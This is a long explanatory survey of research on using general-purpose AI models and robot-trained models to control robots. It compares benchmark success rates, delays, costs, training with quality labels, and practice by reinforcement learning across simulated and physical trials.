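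The model can also learn from examples placed in its input, without any change to its parameters. On five other tasks, Astra succeeded 64% of the time both without examples and with a series of images from a successful demonstration. Written steps raised this to 78%, and images, written steps and recorded arm movements together raised it to 86%. In one task, a microwave door blocked Astra's repeated attempts to grasp a mug from above. With the recorded movements, it approached from another angle, adapting the demonstration to the new scene instead of replaying it. However, robot-trained models may make better use of examples. In a small trial on a physical robot, *VICTR* (2026) found that demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped the paper's own system, which is based on π0.5.

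### Direct and hybrid control in Galbot's tests

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robot maker Galbot, compares the two kinds of control in simulated tests across six domains: grippers, hands with fingers, mobile robots with arms, navigation, walking, and humanoids that walk and handle objects. In the hybrid version of the manipulation tests, π0.5 proposes a series of commands, and Astra either lets the robot carry out the first few or replaces them with its own short correction.

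| Test | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: one arm, simple tasks | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| RoboDojo: two arms, harder tasks | 26% | 48% | 16% |
| Hands with fingers (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 61.6 | 44.2 |
| RoboCasa365: arm on a moving base | 33% | 39% | 23% |

RoboLab mostly involves picking up the right object and putting it in the right place. Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 trials and π0.5 in 18. Adding π0.5 to Astra lowered Astra's total to 46, probably because Astra had to correct π0.5's proposals when they did not suit the task.

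The RoboDojo tasks include folding clothes and building a tower, which need two coordinated arms and continuous contact. Galbot mostly picked tasks that π0.5 usually failed, and used a version of π0.5 trained on RoboDojo. On these tasks, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the steps in hybrid control. It contributed most where the movement was difficult. On folding clothes, the hybrid system scored 100 points and Astra alone scored 40. On sorting objects by category, where the difficulty is choosing the right object, Astra alone scored 100 and the hybrid system scored 71.

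Astra is weakest at controlling fingers. In one test, a simulated hand held a block and had to keep turning it at a set speed. Astra and a controller trained specifically for this task both held on to the block in all five runs. The trained controller kept the block close to the target angle 63.5% of the time, while Astra did so 4.4% of the time. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go and take a new position while others support it, but Astra mostly kept its initial grip.

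Astra did best relative to π0.5 on new combinations of skills. The RoboCasa365 tasks included five multi-step ones that π0.5 had not trained on. In 25 attempts per system, Astra on its own succeeded 14 times, the hybrid system 9 times and π0.5 once. This result is directly relevant to the requirement to do new tasks by recombining skills. But Astra succeeded in only 4 of 25 attempts at the multi-step tasks that π0.5 had trained on. All of these tasks were equally new to Astra, so its results depend heavily on which tasks a test includes.

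Navigation also suits a general-purpose model, because the software reduces every movement to a short step forward or a turn. With a single forward camera and no map, Astra followed written directions to the right place in 39 of 50 attempts on one dataset and 46 of 50 on another. The best of the trained navigation systems that Galbot ran succeeded in 35 and 36. Astra did worse when it had to search for an object without directions, finding it in 28 of 50 and 41 of 50 attempts. It still succeeded more often than the trained systems, but took long detours.

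### Five attempts at walking

For walking, Galbot had Astra describe the motion of a humanoid's entire body as a target for a trained controller. Each description covered half a second and contained 1,625 numbers, 65 for each of 25 moments. None of five attempts at an obstacle course reached the goal. The robot fell in the first and made almost no progress in the next three. Before the fifth, Astra received a recording of walking from another course. The robot then stayed upright for 30 seconds but stopped 6.5 metres from the goal. A trained motion generator reached the goal in 13 seconds. Astra kept notes from one attempt to the next, so the five attempts were not independent and are weak evidence of its average success rate.

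When a trained whole-body controller handled balance and coordination, Astra only had to choose commands such as where the humanoid should move and reach. With this setup, it succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts at picking up, carrying and handing over objects.

The final walking attempt also illustrates the delay. Astra needed 250 calls, which took an average of 39.86 seconds each:

250 × 39.86 s = 9,965 s ≈ 2.8 hours

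The robot moved for 30 seconds in that time, so Astra ran about 330 times slower than real time. The experiment was possible only because the simulation paused during every call. A physical humanoid with one foot in the air cannot wait 40 seconds for its next command. The trained motion generator, by comparison, took about 0.08 seconds.

Delays matter less in tabletop tasks, where a block stays in place while the model computes. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 7.8 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-Plus and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo. *LEASH* (2026) cites an NVIDIA test on RoboLab-120, a larger set of RoboLab-style tasks, in which Astra succeeded far more often than π0.5 but took about 285 times as long per call.

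The cost is also high, because each call includes the history of earlier images and commands. Galbot's 50 RoboDojo attempts used 1.13 billion tokens with Astra alone, or 87 million per success, and 625 million with Astra and π0.5 together, or 26 million per success. Almost all of these tokens are repeated input, which providers store and charge less for. At about $1 per million tokens, an estimate from another Astra study with a similar share of repeated input, each success cost about $87 with Astra alone and $26 with π0.5. Hybrid control doesn't always reduce the number of calls, because Astra still has to review π0.5's proposals. On RoboCasa365, Astra needed more calls with π0.5 than without it.

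A model can reduce the delay by writing a program to handle the movements that need quick reactions. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), a robot had to press an elevator button. Without being asked, Astra wrote a short program that used camera images to guide the movement. Supplying the robot's exact geometry and camera data cut the average completion time in simulation by 57%, and supplying records of earlier successes cut it by 69%. A program can react in milliseconds, but only to situations that the model anticipated when writing it.

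### RoboDojo results from 16% to 82%

Another large study, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a joint research team, appears on the site of SenseNova, the AI brand of the Chinese company SenseTime. It reports a RoboDojo success rate of 81.9%, while Galbot reports 26% for direct control with the same model. The rates differ because the tests were run under different conditions.

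| Study | Conditions | Success on RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|
| SenseNova | Astra alone, no demonstrations | 15.6% |
| Galbot | Astra alone, ten selected tasks | 26% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Astra with demonstrations, all 42 tasks | 26.9% |
| SenseNova | Astra with demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Galbot | Astra with π0.5, ten selected tasks | 48% |
| SenseNova | Astra with demonstrations and π0.5 | 54.2% |
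| SenseNova | Astra with demonstrations, ten times the steps | 81.9% |

The step limit matters most. RoboDojo normally ends an attempt after 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, depending on the task. Its designers set these limits for trained models, which rarely recover from a mistake. Astra often detects that a grasp has failed and tries something else, so extra steps turn many failures into successes. But an attempt of normal length took 55 minutes to compute on average, and an attempt with the longer limit took more than three hours. The 81.9% result therefore reflects what Astra can eventually do when speed doesn't matter and a failed grasp does no damage.

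Recorded demonstrations roughly doubled Astra's success rate at the normal step limit. Before the tests, Astra used the training demonstrations for each task to prepare notes, reference movements and small programs. The demonstrations help less when they do not match the test. On RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, which have no demonstrations of their own, Astra had its lowest success rate even when allowed ten times as many steps.

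Astra's success with π0.5 depended on how the two models were combined. When Astra only gave π0.5 subgoals in words and didn't check its movements, the pair succeeded 5.8% of the time, less often than Astra alone. When Astra reviewed each proposed movement before the robot carried it out, success rose to 23.6%. Reviewing four movements at a time raised success slightly further, to 25.8%, and used 64% fewer tokens.

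The researchers also varied the form of the commands. Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time when it gave target positions for the hand, 18.1% when it gave directions and distances, and 9.7% when it set joint angles. Moving a hand 5 centimetres forward means changing several joints at once, by amounts that depend on the length of each part of the arm, whereas the direction and distance can be read more or less directly from the image. Letting Astra choose how many movements to issue at a time, from one to four, raised success to 20.0%. Always issuing four lowered it to 11.4%.

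Zhou and colleagues found that Astra succeeded in 76.0% of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, more than any trained model in their comparison, but in only 11.1% on LIBERO-GeoMotion, a test they designed. The 36 scenes in LIBERO-GeoMotion have simple goals that require exact movements, such as standing a book in a narrow slot or turning a long bar to fit through a gap. In one failure, Astra carried a mango towards the right place but knocked over a vase on the way.

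The difficulty of the movements explains only part of the difference, because Astra had demonstrations in its input when it scored 76.0% on RoboTwin but not when it scored 11.1% on LIBERO-GeoMotion. With demonstrations, it succeeded in 50.0% of the LIBERO-GeoMotion scenes, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 76.0%. The robot's hands also matter. On a test with a humanoid that has fingers, Astra succeeded only 19.0% of the time even with demonstrations, while the best of the trained models in the comparison reached 60.5%.

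### Physical robots

Zhou and colleagues also tested Astra on a two-armed robot on wheels, with five attempts at each of five tasks. Without examples, it succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts, five of them at putting a block on a plate. It never grasped a mango that was too long for the gripper and had to be turned or approached at an angle to avoid a peach. With one demonstration of a similar task, it grasped the mango in three of five attempts, and the total rose to 20 of 25. In a task exchanging fruit and vegetables on a shelf, the robot knocked the shelf over. Some attempts took about 20 minutes.

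The SenseNova study tested Astra on eight physical robots, from single arms to a Unitree G1 humanoid. Astra received written descriptions of each robot, and sometimes advice about the task, but no demonstrations or other new robot data. It could operate all eight, which is strong evidence on the requirement to transfer to new bodies. A human expert still had to write much of the description. On one robot with fingers, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object, then succeeded in three out of three after a person wrote out suitable grasps.

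Success depended much more on the task than on the robot. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts, but it found what it was looking for in only 9 of 23 attempts with one mobile robot and never inserted a plug in 11 attempts across three robots. Astra also moved an arm to get a better view, which trained models rarely do. While one arm held a flower above a vase, neither of Astra's usual views showed the opening, so it moved the other arm until that arm's wrist camera showed it. People who teleoperate robots can look at the vase themselves, so the recordings used to train models contain few examples of this.

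More time helps less on a physical robot than in simulation. Two plug attempts ended when the arm hit something and shut down, and another robot's finger motors stalled and reached 62 °C. The humanoid stood waiting for about 90% of each run, and a single attempt at handling an object took over an hour.

The team then built a simulated apartment in which time continues while the model computes. While frying an egg, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But the decision took 8 seconds, and the robot didn't turn the burner off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg was charred. In another run, the refrigerator stayed open for almost eight minutes while the robot carried fruit to the table. The robot eventually closed the door, so a test that checks only the final state would miss the delay. These are a few selected examples with no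 success rate, but they show a problem hidden by simulations that pause while the model computes.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared Astra with conventional robot software, rather than with a robot-trained model, on a physical two-armed robot. On the harder of two tests, which required selecting the right object, Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts and the conventional software in 30%. An attempt cost about $5. On the easier test, Astra succeeded in only 25% of attempts when it had to choose from a list of prepared movements with text descriptions.

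### Demonstrations with prepared skills

Ready-made skills can work well if they are flexible enough. In HomeBody, GPT Astra calls skills from a library that contains navigation, picking, placing, opening a drawer and picking from a drawer. Huh and colleagues first had a Unitree G1 explore an unfamiliar kitchen, with Astra choosing where it should stop and look. Astra then built a 3D model of the room from the recorded video, laser scans and joint positions, so that it could plan around objects the robot no longer saw.

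In one demonstration, a person says they forgot their medicine and asks the robot to fetch it and throw out a spoiled carton. Astra finds the right drawer in the stored images and calls the drawer skill, which lines the robot up with the handle, hooks it and walks the robot backwards. If a grasp fails, the skill retries on its own and reports the result, and Astra can then change the plan. Astra needed no training data from this kitchen, but the robot can do only what its skills cover. Opening a jar with a screw lid, for example, would require another skill. HomeBody therefore provides evidence about planning and memory in new places, but little about whether a general-purpose model can produce new movements.

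Rao describes two demonstrations of Gemini 4 Argon with physical robots. In one, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot picks up soda cans and drops them in a pedal bin. Argon builds a simulated copy of the bin and practises standing on three legs in simulation before the real robot steps on the pedal. The prompt includes a reference to an existing skill for handling objects with Spot and an instruction to have two other agents check the position of the foot and the hand.

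In the other demonstration, Argon uses a simple arm to stand a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. Software draws a grid of 2-centimetre squares, labelled with coordinates, over the wrist camera's image, so the model can read positions instead of estimating them. Its commands, such as grasping at a given point or lowering an object until it touches something, are higher-level than GPT-GEAR's. An easy task takes two to four calls and a delicate one 8 to 20. Neither Rao nor Huh and colleagues give success rates, so their videos show only that the robots completed these tasks at least once.

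### Newer models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and several groups tested it within days. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, has a test called Ember-0, with 16 tasks for a physical two-armed robot and 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. The new model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. The average delay per call fell from 15 seconds to 10.1 seconds.

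Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1. Each model gets five practice attempts per task, keeps its notes and code, and is then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes playing a toy piano or adding on an abacus. The models did much worse at housework. In 90 attempts between them, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher and no laundry in the washing machine.

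According to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for handling objects in Robots' Last Exam, a workplace test based on jobs such as making milk tea and coffee.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks in one ranking. General-purpose models now hold the first two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the best system completes 43% of the tasks in at least four of five attempts, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject. It acknowledges that the systems are slow and that most tasks on physical robots remain unsolved.

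### Replacing trained robot models or supervising them

These results support two views of what comes next. The first is that general-purpose models will take over robot control, as they have taken over translation and other tasks that once had their own systems. The main argument is that the models are improving quickly, with success on Ember-0 doubling in two months. Developers also train them for many other purposes, so robots benefit from investment that no robotics company could afford. And the models do best on new combinations of skills and new robot bodies, where trained robot models are weakest.

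The other view is that general-purpose models will keep supervising faster models trained for robots, mainly because of their delay. A robot controlled in 0.6-second chunks of action needs a new chunk about every 0.3 seconds to move without pauses, and GPT-6.2 Astra takes more than 30 times as long. If the delay kept falling by a third every two months, as it did between the two Astra versions, it would reach 0.3 seconds after about 18 months, in mid-2028. But that projection rests on only two measurements, and these models are accurate partly because of extra reasoning, which takes time. Astra also failed to turn a block in a hand when the simulation waited for it, so delay does not explain that failure.

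Robot-trained models are also getting cheaper and more general. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) advertises a world-action model that can control unfamiliar two-armed robots from $3 an hour, less than Toropov paid for one attempt with Astra. General-purpose models may speed up this progress. Rao suggests using Argon to label robot recordings and build simulations.

But supervision works only if the trained model proposes useful actions. With a version of π0.5 trained for RoboDojo, hybrid control nearly doubled Astra's success. On RoboLab and on RoboCasa365's unfamiliar multi-step tasks, where π0.5 was less well prepared, Astra did better alone. A general controller will constantly face tasks that its trained model was not trained for, so it would have to recognize when to take over. Astra does this inconsistently. On RoboCasa365, the hybrid system failed all five attempts at setting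 a mug under a coffee machine, while π0.5 alone completed three.

Direct control already works for moving rigid objects with a gripper when nothing else in the scene moves and speed doesn't matter. Tasks that involve fingers, balance, steady contact or moving objects still need a trained layer. The two approaches could also merge, as in ScaleVLA, whose large backbone generates no text. This design removes most of the delay, but it also removes the written reasoning that Astra uses to notice and correct mistakes, and it requires robot data again.

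## Trials of robot-trained models on physical robots

Models trained for robots avoid the long delays of GPT-6 Astra. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, computes an action chunk in 38 to 127 milliseconds on one data-centre processor. Robots in these trials can therefore move at normal speed and react when someone moves a cup. Places, tasks and robot bodies that the training data did not cover are a harder test for these models.

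### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes trials in homes that were not in the training data. The company instructed wheeled robots with arms to put dishes in the sink, make a bed or clear the floor in kitchens and bedrooms. π0.5 first writes the next step in words, such as picking up the pillow, then generates one second of movement to carry it out. One network therefore does the work of both System 2 and System 1.

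On the cleaning tasks, the robot completed 83% of the steps. In another test, which included kinds of object missing from its training data, it put 94% of the named objects in a drawer. These are averages over steps or objects, so the success rate for whole chores is lower. If a chore has five steps and each succeeds 83% of the time independently, the robot finishes all five in 39% of attempts.

π0.5's success in new homes rose with the number of places in its training data. With about 100 places, it did almost as well as a version also trained in the test homes. Most of the data came from other kinds of robot, and only about 400 hours came from the wheeled robots used in the trials. When Physical Intelligence removed recordings of stationary robots in other homes from the training data, success on the cleaning steps fell from 83% to 57%.

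These results are encouraging for the requirement that robots work in new places, since a hundred homes is a manageable number. But only the places and some of the objects were new. The company wasn't trying to teach new skills or fine finger work, and it acknowledges that the robot often made mistakes in planning and movement.

### What goes into π0.7's prompt

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues also aimed for new skills. Their model has about 5 billion parameters, with 4 billion in a VLM backbone and 860 million in an action expert. It combines flow matching with knowledge insulation and can use up to six past images from each camera. The main change from earlier models is that the prompt describes how to do a task as well as what to do.

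The prompt for peeling vegetables names the task and the current step, picking up the peeler. It then gives a length of 8,000 time steps (160 seconds at 50 commands a second), a quality of 5 out of 5 and a statement that the robot makes no mistake. The last entry determines whether the model outputs joint positions or hand positions.

The prompt can also include pictures of the goal. An instruction to open the fridge door doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, but a picture can show it. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters takes the current camera images and the instruction, and draws what the cameras should show at the end of the step. This takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors. The robot keeps moving meanwhile, and the generator draws new pictures every four seconds or whenever the step changes.

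Ai and colleagues put goal pictures in only a quarter of the examples in each training batch. Goal pictures make the task close to the inverse dynamics that DreamZero learns, and the model trains much faster with them. They also left out other parts of the prompt at random during training so that π0.7 would work with whichever parts a user supplies.

### Why labels make failed attempts useful

Every test of a robot produces recordings, and many show failures such as dropped cups and crooked folds. A model trained to imitate these recordings learns to repeat the failures. Developers therefore tend to filter out failed attempts, but this also removes good movements, because a robot that drops a cup at the last moment may have reached for it well.

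Ai and colleagues kept the poor recordings and labelled each with the length of the attempt and a quality score from 1 to 5. People also marked the stretches in which the robot made a mistake. When π0.7 controls a robot, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a length within the fastest 15% of the recordings.

The rules of probability explain why this works:

p(a | o, q) = p(a | o) × p(q | o, a) / p(q | o)

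Here a is a movement, o is what the robot observes and q is the quality score. Suppose the gripper takes a shirt by the seam in 30% of the recordings and by the middle in 70%, and that 80% of the seam grasps and 20% of the middle grasps lead to a fold of quality 5. A model trained without the quality scores grasps the seam 30% of the time, as in the recordings. A model trained with them and prompted for quality 5 grasps the seam (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%, of the time.

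On difficult tasks the team strengthened the effect with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. The model computes the movement with and without the labels, then exaggerates the difference. At the lowest strength the team used, the probability of the seam grasp would ideally rise to about 91%. However, labels can only make a movement more likely if the model has learned it, so if every recording shows a clumsy grasp, requesting quality 5 won't produce a better one.

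Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked their recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%, each time with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as the team added worse recordings, while those without could get worse. Poor attempts also include situations that are rare in careful demonstrations, such as a shirt slipped halfway off the table, which probably helps the robot to recover from them.

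### Instructions that contradict the training data

A robot model trained on only one way of doing a kitchen chore may repeat it regardless of the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested for this by reversing a chore. In the training data, robots put trash in a trash bin and dishes in a tub. In the test, the robot had to sort 12 objects, putting the trash in the tub and the dishes in the bin. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and its successor π0.6.

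A second reversal, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, was harder. The team had collected recordings of the move from fridge to microwave but none of the reverse, and π0.7 did it well only when given goal pictures. The image generator had learned from web images and video, so it could draw a plate in a fridge even though the robot recordings always showed the plate leaving it.

Pictures also helped with indirect requests, such as one for the object the speaker would use to eat soup. All the models could follow plain instructions to pick up a spoon, but π0.7 was clearly better at the indirect ones. The team also tested the models on 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data, and π0.7 again followed more of them than its predecessors.

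### Folding shirts with heavier arms

Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its laundry folding with small, light arms. Ai and colleagues then tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which nobody had used to record laundry folding. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, stand at the sides of the table and accept 20 commands a second instead of 50.

For comparison, ten people attempted the same task by teleoperation. They were among the company's most experienced 2% of operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. A fold counted as a success only if it received full marks for every stage and for the final result.

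| | Task progress | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with goal pictures | 85.6% | 80% |
| Ten experienced operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

With 30 attempts, the operators' success rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the true rates could differ in either direction despite the near tie. People would also improve quickly after three tries. Each shirt began flat on the table, so the robot didn't have to pull it out of a basket and find the sleeves.

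π0.7 used different movements on the new arms. Operators of the small robot usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 lowered the UR5e's gripper vertically, which suits the arm's position over the table. To put a shirt in a paper bag, the small robot has to hold the bag open with one arm and insert the shirt with the other. A single UR5e arm is tall enough to drop the shirt in from above, and π0.7 did this rather than replay the recorded path, which would have failed.

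However, π0.7's training data already included other tasks with UR5e arms, though they were among the rarest robots in the data. The trial shows a skill transferring between two robots in the training data, both with simple two-fingered grippers. A robot with a type of hand absent from that data would be a much harder test.

### An air fryer, with and without coaching

Ai and colleagues also tried tasks for which they had deliberately collected no robot data. Some took only a few seconds, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan, and π0.7 could do these from a plain instruction. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer was harder because the robot has to open the fryer, pick up the potato, put it in and close the fryer. Such tasks can take up to five minutes.

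Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot made several false starts and completed part of the task when told only to load the potato. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, for example by telling it to grasp the fryer's handle with the left hand. Earlier models made very little progress even with coaching, because they could not follow such detailed instructions in an unfamiliar situation.

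The coach does the planning here, so a coached success is better evidence that the robot can follow instructions than that it can work out a sequence of steps. The team then used the spoken instructions from several sessions to train another copy of the model as a planner, which looks at the scene and writes the next instruction. With this planner, the robot worked on its own about as well as it had with the coach, and nobody had to steer its arms at any point. A household could teach a chore this way with little effort, provided that the robot can already make the necessary movements.

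It is difficult to establish whether the air fryer was new to the model. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings in which a robot pushes an air fryer's basket closed, and some relevant data in the open DROID collection. The backbone's training data presumably also included web images of air fryers. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they cannot say for certain which tasks are unseen, but argue that the practical benefit is the same if the model recombines pieces of what it learned in training.

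Performance on the short new tasks dropped substantially when the team removed the 20% of robot recordings with the most varied tasks, but far less when it removed a random 20%. π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at familiar tasks, but in 60–80% of attempts at new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. These lower rates are still far above DreamZero's 22.5% for complete success at unseen tasks, although the tasks and the scoring differ.

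### A humanoid from feet to fingertips

π0.7's robots roll on wheels or stay in one place. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 also controls Apollo 2, a humanoid from the company Apptronik. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes one trial in which Apollo walks to a table, picks up a watering can, steps over to some shelves and puts the can in a green bin at the bottom. The same trained model, without separate versions for each body, also runs a pair of Franka arms.

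Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the success rates from DeepMind's charts:

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
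| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

Picking something up from the floor is the least reliable of the three whole-body tasks. The robot has to bend or crouch while keeping its balance, and its arms and knees can block its view of the object. A home robot would often need to do this, for example to tidy a child's room, and a failure rate of more than half is far too high for that.

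The two bulb tasks use the same hand and the same object, yet their success rates are 56 percentage points apart. Unscrewing starts with the threads already engaged, and once the bulb is loose the robot only has to hold on to it. To screw a bulb in, the robot first has to line up two threads it can't see and push lightly while turning. If the bulb is tilted by a few degrees, it jams. All five success rates for the SharpaWave hand are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts per task. Even with so few attempts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

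Humanoid Guide interprets the results as showing that work with grippers is becoming reliable while work with human-like hands remains fragile. The tasks were different, so the table can't be used to measure how much harder a hand is to control, but it suggests that a gripper is the better purchase for a customer with a simple job. DeepMind calls work with several fingers challenging and says that the humanoid needs to move faster. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the robots as slow and clumsy at the most intricate tasks.

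### New arms with fewer than 200 examples

A smaller model in the same family, On-Device 2, runs on the robot's own computer. Parada reports that it usually adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 demonstrations, which take a few hours to collect and train on.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports tests of the model on two robots that were left out of its main training. As the data per task increased, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101, a cheap small arm, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot. With the most data, the previous version of the model reached 6.7% on the SO101 and 33.3% on the Dexmate.

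With a few hours of data, the robot failed between a quarter and a half of the time. That is a good start for an engineer who plans to collect more data, but not a finished product. Google DeepMind also states that On-Device 2 has limited ability with unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints. Quick adaptation to another pair of arms is therefore weak evidence that the model would adapt quickly to a 22-joint hand, where each finger needs its own commands.

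### Gemini Robotics 2.5

DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, little more than three months after version 2. The company tested it in the laboratory on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), success rose by 30–100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the kind of task, and the robots worked 20–30% faster. DeepMind also reports 96% success at sorting metal brackets in a trial at Mercedes-Benz, though this is a much narrower job than the laboratory tasks.

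Relative gains are hard to interpret without the starting points. A task that succeeded 36% of the time would reach 47% with the smallest gain and 72% with the largest. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity" with 22-joint hands, but July's results give reason to doubt this. Of the five tasks that version 2 attempted with such a hand, four had success rates between 32% and 44%. Even if all four rates had doubled, the robot would still fail in 12% to 36% of attempts at jobs like sealing a bag, which adults almost never get wrong.

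The models' rate of improvement is more impressive than their current performance. In March 2025 the first Gemini Robotics models mainly controlled the upper body for work at tables, and twenty months later one model controls walking, bending and finger movements. Gains in speed also matter commercially. A job that took a minute now takes 46 to 50 seconds, so a robot working all day completes about 20 to 30% more jobs.

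### Practice on the robot

Robots trained only on demonstrations are seldom reliable, because the recordings contain few of the mistakes the robot will make and so few examples of how to recover from them. These robots are also slow, because they imitate teleoperators, who work more slowly than people using their own hands. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead makes its own attempts, and training uses a signal of success or failure to make the successful movements more likely.

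Physical Intelligence applied this to a VLA in *π∗0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). Its method, Recap, combines demonstrations with the robot's own attempts, including moments when a person takes over to correct it. One network learns to estimate the time left until the task is finished, with failed attempts counted as very long. Comparing the estimates before and after a series of movements indicates whether those movements helped.

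Suppose the robot is making espresso and the network estimates that 60 seconds remain. Five seconds later, 55 should remain. If the new estimate is 50, the robot has gained five seconds, and Recap labels those movements as good. If the coffee holder slips and the estimate rises to 70, the robot has lost 15 seconds, and Recap labels the movements as bad. The model then trains on all the movements with their labels and is afterwards prompted to produce good ones. π0.7's quality scores work on the same principle, except that people assign them.

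On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company had one robot make espresso for 13 hours and another fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

If a company can name a job in advance, having the robot practise it is a cheaper way to halve failures than collecting the much larger amount of broad data that Xiaomi's results imply. But Recap produced a separate specialist model for each task. Ai and colleagues therefore added the specialists' recorded attempts to π0.7's training data. The single general model then matched the specialists' success rates on laundry, espresso and box building, and completed more boxes and difficult laundry items per hour than they did. When the team left out the robots' own attempts or the labels, π0.7 did worse on all of these tasks, especially in throughput.

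This suggests a cycle in which robots practise separate jobs and one model is then trained on the results. Physical Intelligence used the same approach to combine speed with the ability to do many jobs. Developers previously had to choose between the two. The cycle has been shown for only a handful of jobs, each of which needed many hours of attempts.

Other methods need much less practice. Luo and colleagues, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trained small networks for individual tasks while a person occasionally corrected the robot. After one to two and a half hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast.

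*RL Token* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, brings this speed to large models. Updating billions of parameters after every few attempts is too slow, so the researchers compress the VLA's internal features into one vector and train only a small network on top. This network adjusts the VLA's movements, and a penalty keeps the adjustments small. The team tested this on installing screws, fastening zip ties and plugging in chargers and Ethernet cables. After at most a few hours of practice, the robots did the hardest part of a task up to three times as fast as before, and on some tasks they were faster than human teleoperators.

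All these methods need a reliable way to recognize success, and a person or machine has to reset the task before each new attempt, for example by unplugging the cable. A factory can arrange both for one cable. In a home, an hour of practice for each of a hundred chores would mean a hundred hours of supervised practice, with some mistakes involving fragile belongings. Robots that share what they learn could each need less practice, but only if practice in one home also helps in the next.

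### Rodney Brooks and the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, argues that this whole line of work is missing the most important data, which comes from touch. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) is aimed at companies that want to teach humanoids by showing them video of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them near each fingertip. Brooks cites an experiment in which a woman with numb fingertips took about four times as long as usual to light a match, although she could see it clearly.

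Brooks also argues that networks succeeded in learning speech, images and text partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record and compress those signals for human ears and eyes. He says no comparable tradition exists for touch, and that more video won't help because it leaves out the touch signals that human dexterity depends on.

Trials with grippers show that robots can do a range of tasks without touch data. π0.7 receives camera images and joint positions but no touch data, and it can fold shirts, make espresso and peel vegetables. Cameras on the wrists can show cloth stretching between the fingers. Joint positions also indicate some contact forces, because the motors in these robots behave like springs and push harder as an arm falls further behind its target. An arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre that stops 1 centimetre short presses with 5 newtons, about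 the weight of half a litre of water. Friction in the gears hides contacts much lighter than this.

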